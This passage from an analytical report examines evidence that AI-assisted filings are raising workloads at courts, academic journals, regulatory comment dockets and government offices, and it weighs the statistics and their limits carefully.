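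This evidence doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, which leaves no group of courts without AI to compare with. Shah and Levy write that they "do not claim to identify a causal effect" and say only that the figures are hard to explain unless AI played some role. In their conclusion, they are less careful and call the increase "technology-driven", which the reply can fairly criticize.

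AI has likely played a substantial role, but nobody can yet measure how large. The explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests, because debt and weaker enforcement give more people a reason to sue, and AI makes suing easier. Together they could bring in more cases than either would alone. For a court planning its staffing, the cause matters mainly because it affects whether the increase will last. An economic recovery might reduce the number of grievances, but people are unlikely to stop using chatbots.

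Georgetown Law also objects to describing these litigants as a burden, because they now settle more often and lose less often. Early settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900, and some of those litigants presumably got something they were owed. Courts still need time to read good cases, so the added workload can be real even if nobody is at fault.

### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes over welfare benefits, pensions and health insurance. Someone who cannot wait a year for a judgment can ask for an urgent provisional ruling, and these urgent cases have risen most sharply. The widely repeated figure of a 55% rise in 2025 covers only urgent cases in one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, according to *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a statement by the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung. The association attributes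 the rise partly to AI.

Other states have seen increases too. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Justiz in BW* (2026) reports almost 60% more urgent cases in Baden-Württemberg. In Hesse, filings rose by almost 20% in 2025 after falling for years, according to Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen (2026). The trend has since accelerated. Sell's *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (2026) reports that from January to July 2026, urgent cases against jobcentres, the offices that pay unemployment benefits, were up 125% nationally on a year earlier, and ordinary suits were up about 19%. By August the president of the Federal Social Court was warning that the courts could stop functioning, in an interview published as *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026).

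The social court in Duisburg (Sozialgericht Duisburg) publishes enough detail to show how such a surge affects a single court. The figures below are from its *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), with judges counted as full-time equivalents.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New urgent applications | 705 | 1,080 | +53% |
| New ordinary suits | 8,865 | 9,770 | +10% |
| Judges | 31.3 | 29.4 | −6% |
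| New cases per judge | 306 | 369 | +21% |
| Cases closed | 11,275 | 10,375 | −8% |
| Cases pending at year end | 10,831 | 11,305 | +4% |
| Average length of a suit | 14.8 months | 13.65 months | −8% |

The average suit became shorter despite the extra filings, as the court's president notes with some satisfaction, but the average covers only suits that the court closed. In both years it closed about 3,550 suits that had lasted less than six months. It closed about 1,100 fewer of the longer ones in 2025, and that alone brings the average down. There may have been fewer old suits left to close, because the backlog had been shrinking for years. Still, the average fell in a year when the court received more cases, closed fewer and ended with a longer queue.

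The urgent cases themselves also seem to require more work. Many end without a formal ruling, for example because the applicant withdraws. But the share that needed a judge's order rose from 34% to 41% at Duisburg and, according to Medienservice Sachsen, from 49% to 58% in Saxony. Neue Richter*innenvereinigung says litigants who rely on chatbots increasingly ignore the court's hints and requests for documents, which may be one reason for the rise. Some chatbots also advise people to apply to the court before they have asked the jobcentre for the benefit.

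If most of the new applications were hopeless, success rates should have fallen sharply. In Saxony, applicants won at least part of what they wanted in 24.4% of urgent orders in 2025, compared with 26.1% the year before. With only 905 orders, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Duisburg's judges believe AI is largely responsible for the jump in urgent cases, which began in the second half of 2025. They describe very long submissions, mostly from people without lawyers, that sometimes rely on invented judgments. The judges have read the files, so their view deserves weight, but they have not published a count of the AI-written ones. The same report links some of the urgent cases to a regional authority's new rules on paying for nursery assistants. Advocacy groups quoted by Sell blame harsher decisions by jobcentres, and about a third of the suits that ended in 2025 succeeded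 at least in part.

The increase also looks less alarming over a longer period. The Duisburg court received 10,850 new cases in 2025, fewer than in any year from 2016 to 2021, when it received up to 13,812 a year. The court is under strain partly because it has fewer judges than it did in 2020.

Australia has seen a similar increase, with even less evidence about its cause. Its Federal Court assigned 861 proceedings involving self-represented people to judges in the year to June 2026, up from 477 a year earlier. The court's figures do not link the increase to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). The 80% rise is large, but two years of data are too few to establish what is normal.

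### What the count of invented citations measures

The best-known numbers about AI in court come from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It collects decisions in which a court or tribunal dealt with material that AI had made up. Usually a lawyer or a self-represented litigant cited a case that does not exist, but some filings contain false quotations or misdescribe real cases. Each entry is one decision, so a filing with twenty invented cases may appear only once.

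A false citation reaches the database only if somebody checks it and finds that it is false, the judge mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin or a contributor finds that decision. Many false citations will be missed. A judge who dismisses a filing because it arrived too late has no reason to look up its citations, and one who spots an invented case may simply ignore it. Duisburg's judges say they regularly see invented law, but a case would qualify only if a judge wrote about the invented law in a decision.

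The database therefore includes only the errors that judges notice and choose to write about. As with the office's error log, the yearly count can stay flat while more errors go unnoticed. It can also rise just because judges have become suspicious and check more citations. A falling count could mean that AI tools have become more accurate, or that fewer people are checking.

The database is still useful because it proves that invented citations reach judges in many countries and shows how courts respond when they find them. To learn how common they are, someone would need to draw a random sample of filings and check every citation, including those in cases where nobody complained. Shah and Levy plan to study the extent of invented citations, among other topics. Checking a sample from a single court is a fairly small job, because a clerk with access to a legal database can look up the citations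 in a few hundred filings.

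## What do journal submission systems show?

Journals keep a fuller record of each submission than courts do. An editor reads the paper and either rejects it without review or sends it to outside reviewers in the same field. The reviewers send back comments and a recommendation, and the editor rejects the paper, accepts it or asks for revisions. Most journals run this process through software that logs every step, so an editor can look up at what stage a paper was rejected, how many people declined to review it and what the reviewers wrote.

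### More papers, and more of them written with AI

The most detailed figures come from Organization Science, a leading management journal. In *More Versus Better*, four of the journal's editors (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,957 new submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to estimate how much AI had contributed to each abstract, from 0 to 100%. In the nearly two years before ChatGPT's release, Pangram rated almost every submission as human-written, so false alarms probably explain little of the AI text it detected later.

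Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. The true change may be larger, because authors already had ChatGPT for a full year of the earlier period. The pandemic had raised submissions by only 20%. The number of papers with little or no AI writing (a score below 15%) fell after ChatGPT's release, while the number in every higher score range grew. By February 2026, most submissions showed some AI use.

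These trends alone can't establish Gartenberg and colleagues' conclusion that AI drove nearly all of the growth. Submissions could have grown for an unrelated reason while authors who would have written a paper anyway switched to drafting it with AI. In that case, the human-written group would still have shrunk, and all of the growth would have appeared in the AI-written groups.

A comparison between business schools is better evidence. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by how much they published in 24 journals, including Organization Science. Some schools then published far more in those journals, which suggests that they reward staff for doing so. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 others that had similar records before the list existed. After ChatGPT's release, monthly submissions per school rose by 0.1 more in the first group than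 in the second, and papers with signs of AI writing accounted for the whole difference.

That adds up to about 58 extra papers a year, at a journal that averaged about 1,350 a year over the period. Career incentives therefore seem to matter, but this comparison accounts for only a small part of the growth. Leaving out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong also shrinks the effect by a third and makes it harder to distinguish from chance.

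Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, followed individual authors instead. They collected 2.1 million preprints, or papers posted online before peer review, from three large archives between January 2018 and June 2024. After an author's first paper with signs of AI writing, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to similar authors who had not adopted AI.

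The increase was largest for people likely to be writing in a second language. It reached 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with at most 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This is what one would expect if AI reduced the effort of writing most for people who had found it hardest.

Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the increase. Researchers with several nearly finished projects may turn to a chatbot because they have so much to write up, and would have posted more papers anyway. The data also end in mid-2024, before much more capable models arrived, so the effect today could be very different.

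The broadest figures come from ScholarOne, submission software that many publishers use. Journals that use it received 33% more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Josh Dahl, who runs the product at its owner, Silverchair. Silverchair sells software to publishers and benefits if they feel they need better tools. But the submission counts come directly from its records, and Dahl says they cannot show whether low-effort AI papers or legitimate growth contributed more.

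Dahl found that submissions grew by 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 papers a quarter in 2025, and by 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Small journals usually have part-time editors and little administrative help, so a surge could hurt them most. But a journal that goes from 11 papers to 20 has grown by about 82%. Some in the smallest group had probably just had a slow quarter or recently launched, and would have grown without any surge.

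Growth in a single quarter can also be misleading. Submissions grew by 17% in the first quarter of 2025 but by only 7% over the whole year, to 3.86 million (Hansen 2026, *The Pressure Point*). If both figures cover the same journals, growth over the rest of that year was about 4%. The 33% increase may last, but only the full figures for 2026 will show whether it does.

### Rejection before review

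Gartenberg and colleagues also tracked what happened to papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. The table below groups these papers by AI score, and each percentage is a share of all the papers in that group.

| | Under 15% | 15–30% | 30–70% | Over 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 2,754 | 771 | 717 | 473 |
| Desk-rejected | 43.7% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 69.6% |
| Rejected after review | 40.8% | 40.5% | 31.0% | 17.5% |
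| Invited to revise | 11.9% | 13.1% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Remainder, probably undecided | 3.5% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 9.7% |

Papers with a little AI writing did about as well as those with almost none. Papers that scored above 30% did much worse, and editors desk-rejected about seven in ten of the most heavily AI-written ones. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors mostly judged these papers to be weak without recognising the text as AI-written.

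The journal is selective and has so far rejected most papers of both kinds, including 87% of the most heavily AI-written papers and 85% of those with little or no AI writing. The main difference is that editors tend to reject the heavily AI-written papers earlier, before reviewers have spent time on them. Reviewers still received 144 of these papers. Of the 98 with a recorded decision, 15% received an invitation to revise, compared with 23% of the papers with little or no AI writing.

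The pattern also does not show that AI makes a given paper worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, heavier AI use no longer predicted rejection. Authors with weaker papers may rely on AI more, or the author's identity may influence editors. Whether AI makes a paper worse matters little for the journal's workload, because somebody has to read the paper either way.

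Desk rejection was about 32 percentage points more common for teams based entirely in countries where English is not the native language. These teams might have gained most from AI, but using it did not narrow the gap. At a 2026 workshop on political communication, many editors from other journals described a similar pattern, according to Neyazi. They had seen more submissions from the Global South without an equivalent rise in publications.

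The first screen at Organization Science held up partly because the journal assigned many more editors to it. The journal raised the number of deputy editors, who make the first decision, from six to eleven, and the number of active senior editors from about 30 to 60. This kept the average load per editor steady or reduced it, though some deputy editors still handle more than 250 papers a year. In terms of the invented office described earlier, the journal added staff hours instead of having editors read each paper faster. But these editors are volunteers, and a journal cannot keep doubling their number.

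They also learn less from skimming. The readability of submitted abstracts was roughly level from 2013 until ChatGPT's release, but by January 2026 it was 1.28 standard deviations lower than in January 2021. Gartenberg and colleagues call this a decline in writing quality, which is debatable because their main measure, Flesch Reading Ease, depends only on the length of words and sentences. The AI-written abstracts were better on other measures, with less passive voice and more specific detail.

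The more serious problem is that complex writing no longer indicates a good paper. Kusumegi and colleagues found that it went with a higher chance of publication among preprints without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted ones. They saw the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference. Losing a sign of quality also causes the damage in Achim's model.

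Paul Ginsparg, who co-founded arXiv and worked on the Kusumegi study, has warned that moderators often cannot spot poor AI papers even by skimming the full text, according to DSHR's Blog's *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026). This seems to conflict with the success of the editors at Organization Science. But arXiv's volunteers make a quick check across many subjects, while a journal editor reads within one field and can take longer. arXiv has since capped how much each person can submit, as Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*

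Editors elsewhere are also rejecting more papers before peer review. ScholarOne journals issued 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. Over that period desk rejections rose by 72%, while decisions of all kinds rose by 43%. Dahl treats desk rejections as a rough measure of submission quality, which would mean that quality has fallen.

But editors may also desk-reject a paper because they have nobody to review it. In December 2026, Turner published a letter in which a journal gave that reason, saying that submissions had increased dramatically and its reviewing capacity had not kept pace (*Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, 2026). This is a single case, but it shows that a desk rejection can have nothing to do with a paper's merits.

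The journal Cyberpsychology received 780 papers in 2025, 55% more than the year before, and desk-rejected 87% of them, according to its *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* (2026). It sent 100 to reviewers, an increase of 8%. These percentages imply that the journal received about 277 more submissions than in 2024 but sent only about seven more to reviewers. If the editors had sent out the same share as in 2024, reviewers would have received about 144.

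The counts would look the same whether nearly all of the extra papers were weak or the editors raised their standard to protect their reviewers. If the editors raised their standard, some authors lost a review that they would have received a year earlier.

### Fewer reviews from each reviewer

The shortage of reviewers began long before ChatGPT. Editors had to invite an average of 1.9 people to get one review in 2013 and 2.4 in 2017, and a report at the time projected that the number would reach 3.6 by 2025, according to Chemistry World. Editors now need 4.5 invitations, more than projected and up from 2.3 in 2018, according to American Nurse's *The Writing Mind*.

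Reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), which summarises ScholarOne data. Editors also sent more than twice as many invitations, so the number of agreed reviews stayed about the same. The pool of reviewers grew by 54%, so the average reviewer took on roughly a third fewer reviews. These last two results are estimates because the dates for the underlying figures do not match exactly.

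If that is about right, journals can get about as many reviews as in 2018 but have many more papers to review. That alone would lead editors to desk-reject more papers, whether or not the papers had got worse.

Some of the refusals may come from asking the wrong people. Silverchair reports that the methods editors use most often to find reviewers have the lowest acceptance rates, while personal relationships work best. For every 100 invitations, editors also wait a combined 407 days for people who say no or never answer.

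### AI-written reviews

Reviewers are using AI too. In Silverchair's survey, 53% said they use it for some part of reviewing, mostly without guidance from the publisher. At Organization Science, over 30% of recent reviews showed some AI writing.

The highest figures come from ICLR, which publishes its reviews online. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that Pangram's detector classified 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference, or 15,899, as entirely AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Emi works for Pangram, which has an interest in finding AI text, but when the company ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, it labeled none as fully AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI to correct spelling and grammar, but a review written entirely by AI could violate its code of ethics.

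A completed review may no longer mean that anyone has read the paper. An AI-written review can arrive on time, run to several pages and contain sensible comments, and the submission system will record it like any other. If the reviewer has not read the paper and the editor relies on the review, the result is nominal review.

AI-written reviews also seem to emphasize different topics. Gartenberg and colleagues counted words associated with five topics and compared reviews of the same paper, adjusting for each reviewer's usual habits. Fully AI-written reviews emphasized theory more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and data less, by slightly more than that. They showed no clear difference in emphasis on statistical methods, the paper's contribution or its clarity. Heavily AI-written reviews also resembled one another more than human-written ones did.

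These shifts are modest, and counting words such as "mechanism" and "sample" is a crude way to judge what a reviewer noticed. But if AI-written reviews do neglect the data, this matters more when anybody can produce a fluent theoretical argument, because a reviewer's most useful contribution may then be to ask where the data came from and whether they support the claims.

This is consistent with the study described earlier, in which an AI reviewer outscored the best human one. Researchers in that study were testing how well AI could review. A busy volunteer who pastes a paper into a chatbot an hour before the deadline may get a much less useful review.

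At ICLR, reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. Emi infers that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. But reviewers who were already more generous, or less sure of the subject, may have been more likely to use AI. If AI does make reviews more lenient, it would strengthen the feedback loop described earlier.

At Organization Science, AI-written reviews had no measurable effect on whether editors rejected a paper. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors set these reviews aside and relied on the human reviewers or their own reading. This protects the decision but takes more work. Their follow-up essay, the Organization Science AI Task Force's *More Versus Better, Part III*, adds that authors now receive fewer good reports and editors must spend longer on each paper.

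### Have published papers become worse?

The evidence so far shows that journals are under growing pressure and that at least one well-staffed journal still stops most weak papers early. It is much harder to tell whether published papers have become less reliable.

At Organization Science, nearly all published abstracts still score below 15% for AI writing, and a few score between 15% and 30%. This is reassuring about the screen, but it is too early to judge because review and revision take so long that much of the recent surge has not had time to reach print.

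A paper rejected by a strict journal can still end up in the peer-reviewed literature. Gartenberg and colleagues searched for the papers that Organization Science had turned down and found 1.9% of the most heavily AI-written ones (about eight papers) in other journals, compared with 0.8% of those with little or no AI writing (about 33 papers). None of the heavily AI-written papers appeared in a selective journal. The counts are small, so the difference may not mean much.

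AI-written text has entered that literature. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that by September 2024, AI had modified up to 22% of the content in computer science papers and up to 9% in the Nature group's journals. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, studied 21.36 million abstracts and found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024, while sentence structure became simpler. The change appeared in both more and less prestigious journals. It may make science harder for the public to read, but a paper with unusual vocabulary can still be sound.

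Entirely AI-generated papers seem to be much rarer among accepted papers than among submissions, at least at ICLR. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, reports that Pangram flagged only 1% of the papers ICLR accepted for 2026. Emi counted 9% of ICLR's submissions as more than half AI-written, and reviewers gave lower scores to papers with more AI text. The two percentages use different definitions, so we can't tell from them exactly how much the reviewers filtered out. NeurIPS also found a surprisingly high share of AI-generated papers among its own position papers, which argue for a view and may be easier for AI to write than reports of experiments.

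All of these studies measure who or what wrote the text. Learning whether published research has got worse would require checking the findings. For example, experts could look for serious errors in random samples of papers from before and after ChatGPT, without knowing which period each paper came from. Software might eventually make such checks inexpensive. Ma cites benchmarks in which automated tools missed too many significant errors to be useful as a filter, though such benchmarks soon become outdated as new models come out.

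Higher volume could also mean more bad papers even if their share did not rise, as in Naito's agency example. Dahl's figures imply that ScholarOne journals accepted about 17% more papers in 2025 than in 2022.

Standards will most likely fall first at small journals, where submissions appear to be growing fastest and editors have the least time. Organization Science could double its senior editors and had four people willing to spend months studying its files. A journal with one part-time editor has neither option, so its standards could fall for years before anyone had the data to show it.

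## Are public comment dockets being flooded?

A US agency that proposes a rule has to consider the comments people send, whereas a journal that runs short of reviewers can turn papers away. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency usually publishes its proposal, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule that includes its response. Most comments go into an online docket at regulations.gov, where anyone can read them.

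The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes in *Tax Regulations* (2026) that an agency must consider every relevant point in the comments but need not change its rule. Courts also expect the agency to answer each significant comment, and people who challenge a rule sometimes argue that the agency did not.

The number of comments has no legal weight. If 50,000 people send the same letter, staff have one argument to answer. The Environmental Protection Agency tells the public that commenting "is not a vote" and that a single well-supported comment often helps it more than a thousand form letters.

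### Why varied wording matters

Agencies find copies with software that compares texts. One common method breaks each comment into short overlapping runs of words, then divides the number of runs that two comments share by the number that appear in either. A 200-word letter has 198 three-word runs. Changing one word in the middle alters three of them. The two versions still share 195 of 201 runs, or 97%, so the software groups them together.

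*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 10.8 million comments from regulations.gov. A fifth of the comments were in 424 groups, each with at least 1,000 near-identical letters. The largest group contained about 98,000 letters on a 2017 review of national monuments.

The method fails when each person's letter has its own wording. "This rule would raise heating bills for pensioners" and "My mother couldn't afford to stay warm if this passes" make much the same point but share no run of three words. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) officials told GAO that AI produces a different comment for each person even when they all make the same point. If the 98,000 people who wrote about national monuments had each used a chatbot, staff spending two minutes on each letter would have needed about 3,300 hours to read them all.

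Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping misses reworded letters, so they probably count some campaign letters as independent comments. They also don't try to identify AI-written text. A rise in unique comments could therefore mean that more people are writing their own, or that campaigns are rewording their letters instead of sending identical copies.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests using AI to group comments by the issues they raise instead of their wording. This is feasible, since Spangher and colleagues used a language model to extract 13.6 million claims from their collection. Grouping comments this way could save much of the reading time, provided someone checks whether comments in a familiar group also contain something new.

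### The 2017 net neutrality docket

The largest flood of public comments on record came in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. Those rules required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The FCC received nearly 22 million comments by the deadline and another three million afterwards, according to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (Balla, Bull and colleagues, 2022).

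Only about 6% of the comments in the FCC's 2017 net neutrality docket were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 arrived in the same second. The New York Attorney General concluded that 9.3 million used false identities, including over seven million from a single submitter.

The false identities were deliberate deception rather than gradual damage, but the episode makes gradual damage harder to detect. About 25 million of the 42.3 million comments that Spangher and colleagues collected for 2016 to 2026 came from this docket. Anyone using yearly totals as a baseline would conclude that flooding peaked in 2017 and then stopped.

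Balla and colleagues nevertheless concluded that mass and automated comments were not a crisis, and knew of no evidence that such comments had done widespread harm to rules. But they interviewed agency staff in 2020, before campaigns could easily use a chatbot to reword every letter.

### Recent federal dockets

Most dockets are still very small. Of ten proposed tax rules that GAO picked at random from those issued since 2017, five had received 11 comments or fewer, and only one had received more than 129. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot* that dockets rarely reach 100,000 comments. Two recent proposals did, one on federal grants and one on whom the census counts. Both were unusually contentious, so they might have drawn that many without AI.

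Even the published totals were unreliable until recently. Anyone attaching a file to a comment could state that it represented up to 999,999 people, and regulations.gov added that number to the total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe a test in which they raised one docket's count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on the grants proposal when there were a little over 164,000. The site's operator removed the question about how many people a comment represented in September 2026, so comparisons with earlier periods should count the individual comments.

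GAO's report gives the clearest official account of AI adding to an agency's work. In 2023 the IRS proposed a rule on digital assets such as cryptocurrency, and the docket now holds 44,821 comments. Some commenters said they had used AI, and others complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency. IRS officials said AI had increased the number of comments and the work of handling them. GAO does not estimate how many comments were AI-written, and the IRS has no way to identify them.

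A proposed tax credit for clean hydrogen drew 29,989 comments the same year, after interest groups gave their members templates. A large docket is therefore weak evidence of AI use. Officials said they had enough staff for both rules at the time and that the comments did not substantially delay either one, but GAO did not test whether staff had missed anything important.

GAO recommended that the IRS write a policy for mass and AI-assisted comments. The Treasury Department, which oversees the IRS, disagreed, saying the existing guidelines draw on long experience and are deliberately flexible. GAO replied that the IRS handbook has no specific guidance on such comments. The IRS has used its software for finding duplicates on only about five proposed rules, partly because uploading the comments can take longer than sorting them by hand.

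Estimates of how much AI-written text reaches dockets vary widely. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a post that Claude wrote from a researcher's prompts, describes a check of all 144 comments in two FCC proceedings. The Pangram detector classified 131 as fully human-written and two as fully AI-generated. The other 11 showed some signs of AI. In one satellite company's filing, the opening sections looked human-written and some of the more routine sections looked AI-written.

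These proceedings dealt with telephone networks and satellite licensing, and most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations. Such commenters often have lawyers to write for them, so they need a chatbot less. The result is therefore weak evidence about dockets where thousands of individuals comment.

A 2025 Education Department docket on student aid had a much higher AI share. Lambert's *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes (Student Financial Aid)* reports that a detector flagged 215 of 707 comments as likely AI-written. The analysis left out comments under 100 words. If none of those were AI-written, the share across all 1,124 comments would be 19%. Lambert works for Originality.ai, which sells the detector, and does not give the detector's false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags.

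The flagged comments averaged 250 words, compared with 185 for the others, so they made up about 37% of the text that staff had to read. Lambert also warns that AI comments were concentrated on the most important topics, because 84% of them mentioned eligibility. But the analysis does not include the number of human-written comments that mentioned it, and eligibility was one of the main subjects of the docket.

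In the largest study, however, Spangher and colleagues conclude that poor comments are not swamping the process. They found that about 30% of comments showed specialist knowledge, including nearly one in ten from individuals. When agencies changed or added a provision, they adopted wording from 11% to 26% of the related comments.

That conclusion applies to the decade as a whole, most of which came before ChatGPT. The researchers also merged near-identical letters before judging quality, so the 30% isn't a share of all the comments an agency receives. To find out whether AI has changed anything, they would need to compare similar dockets from before and after 2022.

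### Southern California's 20,000 emails

The hardest recent case to classify is that of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules to reduce sales of gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments.

The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology. A public affairs consultant hired CiviClick, and his firm's clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* that CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign, though the company does offer AI tools for personalising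 messages.

Some of the emails looked suspicious. Several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, and one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Staff asked 172 of the named senders whether they knew about the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a comment and three said they knew nothing about it.

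Three denials out of five are too few to show that 60% of all the emails were false. Even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the 95% confidence interval for the false share would run from about 15% to 95%, or from 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000 emails.

The uncertainty is greater than this because 167 people did not answer. A person who learns that a stranger has used their name has more reason to reply than one who sent an email and forgot about it. If people whose names were misused were three and a half times as likely to reply, three in five replies would be denials on average even if only 30% of the emails were false. The bias could also run the other way, since an impersonator may supply a contact address that the real person never sees. Without any assumption about the people who did not answer, the number of false emails among the 172 could be anything from 3 to 170.

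The agency says the replies were too few to support a conclusion about the whole batch, but they give it a good reason to investigate further. With 100 replies from a random sample, and few people refusing to answer, it could estimate the share of emails that were false to within about ten percentage points. Neither the existing replies nor such a sample would show whether AI wrote the emails.

It is also unclear whether the emails changed the vote. The consultant said they made a "massive difference", but he had an interest in saying so, and the gas utility and its allies were also lobbying mayors and other local officials. Board members may still have treated the emails as a measure of public opinion, which would give volume more influence than it should have over a federal rule.

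### Separating sincere commenters, campaigns and impersonation

A docket usually shows a comment's text, its date and perhaps a name. The entry can look the same whether a resident used a chatbot to help explain her own view, joined a campaign that drafted the letter for her, or never knew that anyone had used her name. The first two can overlap, because many people in an organised campaign sincerely agree with it. Each of the following checks provides only part of the answer.

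| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI detector | Whether AI probably wrote the text | Whether the named person agrees with it |
| Grouping by argument and arrival time | Signs of a campaign | Whether people joined willingly |
| Sender addresses and other technical data | Whether comments came through one system | Whether its operator had permission |
| Contacting a random sample of senders | Whether people know about their comments | Very little, if few reply |
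| The campaign firm's records | Who signed up and what text they approved | Whether the records are accurate |

Contacting senders and examining the firm's records are the best ways to detect impersonation, and neither requires knowing whether AI was involved. An AI detector would be little help, since the 2017 impersonators didn't use a chatbot. A shared sending address doesn't prove impersonation, because a campaign platform may send emails for people who have agreed to it.

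The main federal guidance predates this problem. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises others on their procedures, recommended that agencies use software to find duplicate comments and consider posting one example from each set of identical comments. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) adds that the guidance covers tools such as reCAPTCHA, which tests whether a website visitor is human. These tools can block automated submissions, but they can't stop a person from pasting in chatbot-written text.

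ACUS also recommended flagging computer-generated comments, which it defined as comments where software replaces both the human writing and the human contact with the agency. A comment that someone drafts with AI but submits personally falls outside that definition. In April 2026, ACUS began looking for consultants for a new project on processing comments, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026).

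### What erosion would look like

Agency staff could miss substantive points among thousands of plausible letters, or officials could stop taking comments seriously. There is no direct evidence yet that AI has caused either problem on a large scale.

Points an agency missed are hard to detect because a final rule can answer the main arguments at length and still overlook an unusual one. A company may notice the omission and sue, but a farmer who explained how a deadline conflicts with the harvest probably won't, even if nobody else raised the problem. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that individuals often supply this kind of first-hand information.

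Agencies' time-saving tools could make this worse. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). This can help staff organise a docket. But if they rely on the totals, they are treating comments as votes and counting the farmer's comment as just another "oppose".

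AI-drafted comments may also give staff less useful information. Spangher and colleagues asked several models how they would change real proposed rules. About 60% of the points from GPT-5-mini, an older OpenAI model, were procedural, compared with 16% of those from people. Only 0.8% of the model's points drew on personal experience, compared with 5.8% of people's. However, the models had no experience of their own to report, and a person who tells a chatbot how a rule would affect her business may get a clearer comment that keeps all the important facts.

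Officials might discount all comments if they can no longer tell which are sincere. A Sierra Club adviser told Planning Magazine, in *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, that the more AI comments there are, "the less credible all comments in general will become". The same article describes a California bill that would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. Since agencies cannot reliably identify such feedback, they could ignore people who wrote their own comments, as well as those who used AI to express a view they really hold.

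## What is happening in government offices and elections?

People send government offices benefit claims, challenges to tax bills, complaints about schools and requests for official documents. Most of these stay in one office's files and never reach a public docket, so outsiders can't download and compare them as researchers did with comments on proposed rules. Schmitz and colleagues instead searched for public statements that AI was straining a service.

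### How 2,288 candidates became 84 cases

The search covered 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries, including the United States, Brazil, Germany and Japan. An AI model proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. After a first check by hand, AI models researched each remaining service and recommended whether to keep it. One of the researchers made the final decision.

A service qualified only if it passed three tests. First, there had to be a specific and plausible way for AI to make the service easier to use, such as by drafting a complaint that people can file online. Second, an official statement or another good source had to describe a change in demand that fitted this explanation, and a rising count alone was not enough. Third, the government or a reputable outsider had to have linked the change to AI.

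This left 84 cases in 11 countries. Officials linked 58 of them to AI, and only outsiders linked the other 26. Courts and legal services account for 19 cases, complaints to regulators for 10 and benefits for 9. The explanation in 87% of the cases was that a person used a chatbot to write legally sophisticated text at almost no cost, then submitted it by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence yet of AI agents using government websites on their own.

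They do not claim that AI caused any of these surges, and they call the strain moderate so far. Only 25 of the cases include volume figures over several years. But they argue that any other explanation would require officials in many places to have made the same mistake independently. That argument has some force, but officials in different countries read the same news about AI, so their judgements are not fully independent.

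The 84 cases also don't show what share of services AI affects, because the model found the 2,288 candidates by looking for services that might be flooded. The researcher who made the final decisions followed the models' recommendation 98% of the time. The models may have been accurate, but no second person coded the cases independently to check.

### Surges that leave no trace in the text

Officials probably find it harder to recognise AI use in short forms than in long letters. Someone may use AI to learn that a benefit exists, work out whether she qualifies and fill in the form. If many people did this, the office would see only an increase in forms, which a recession or a change in the rules could also cause.

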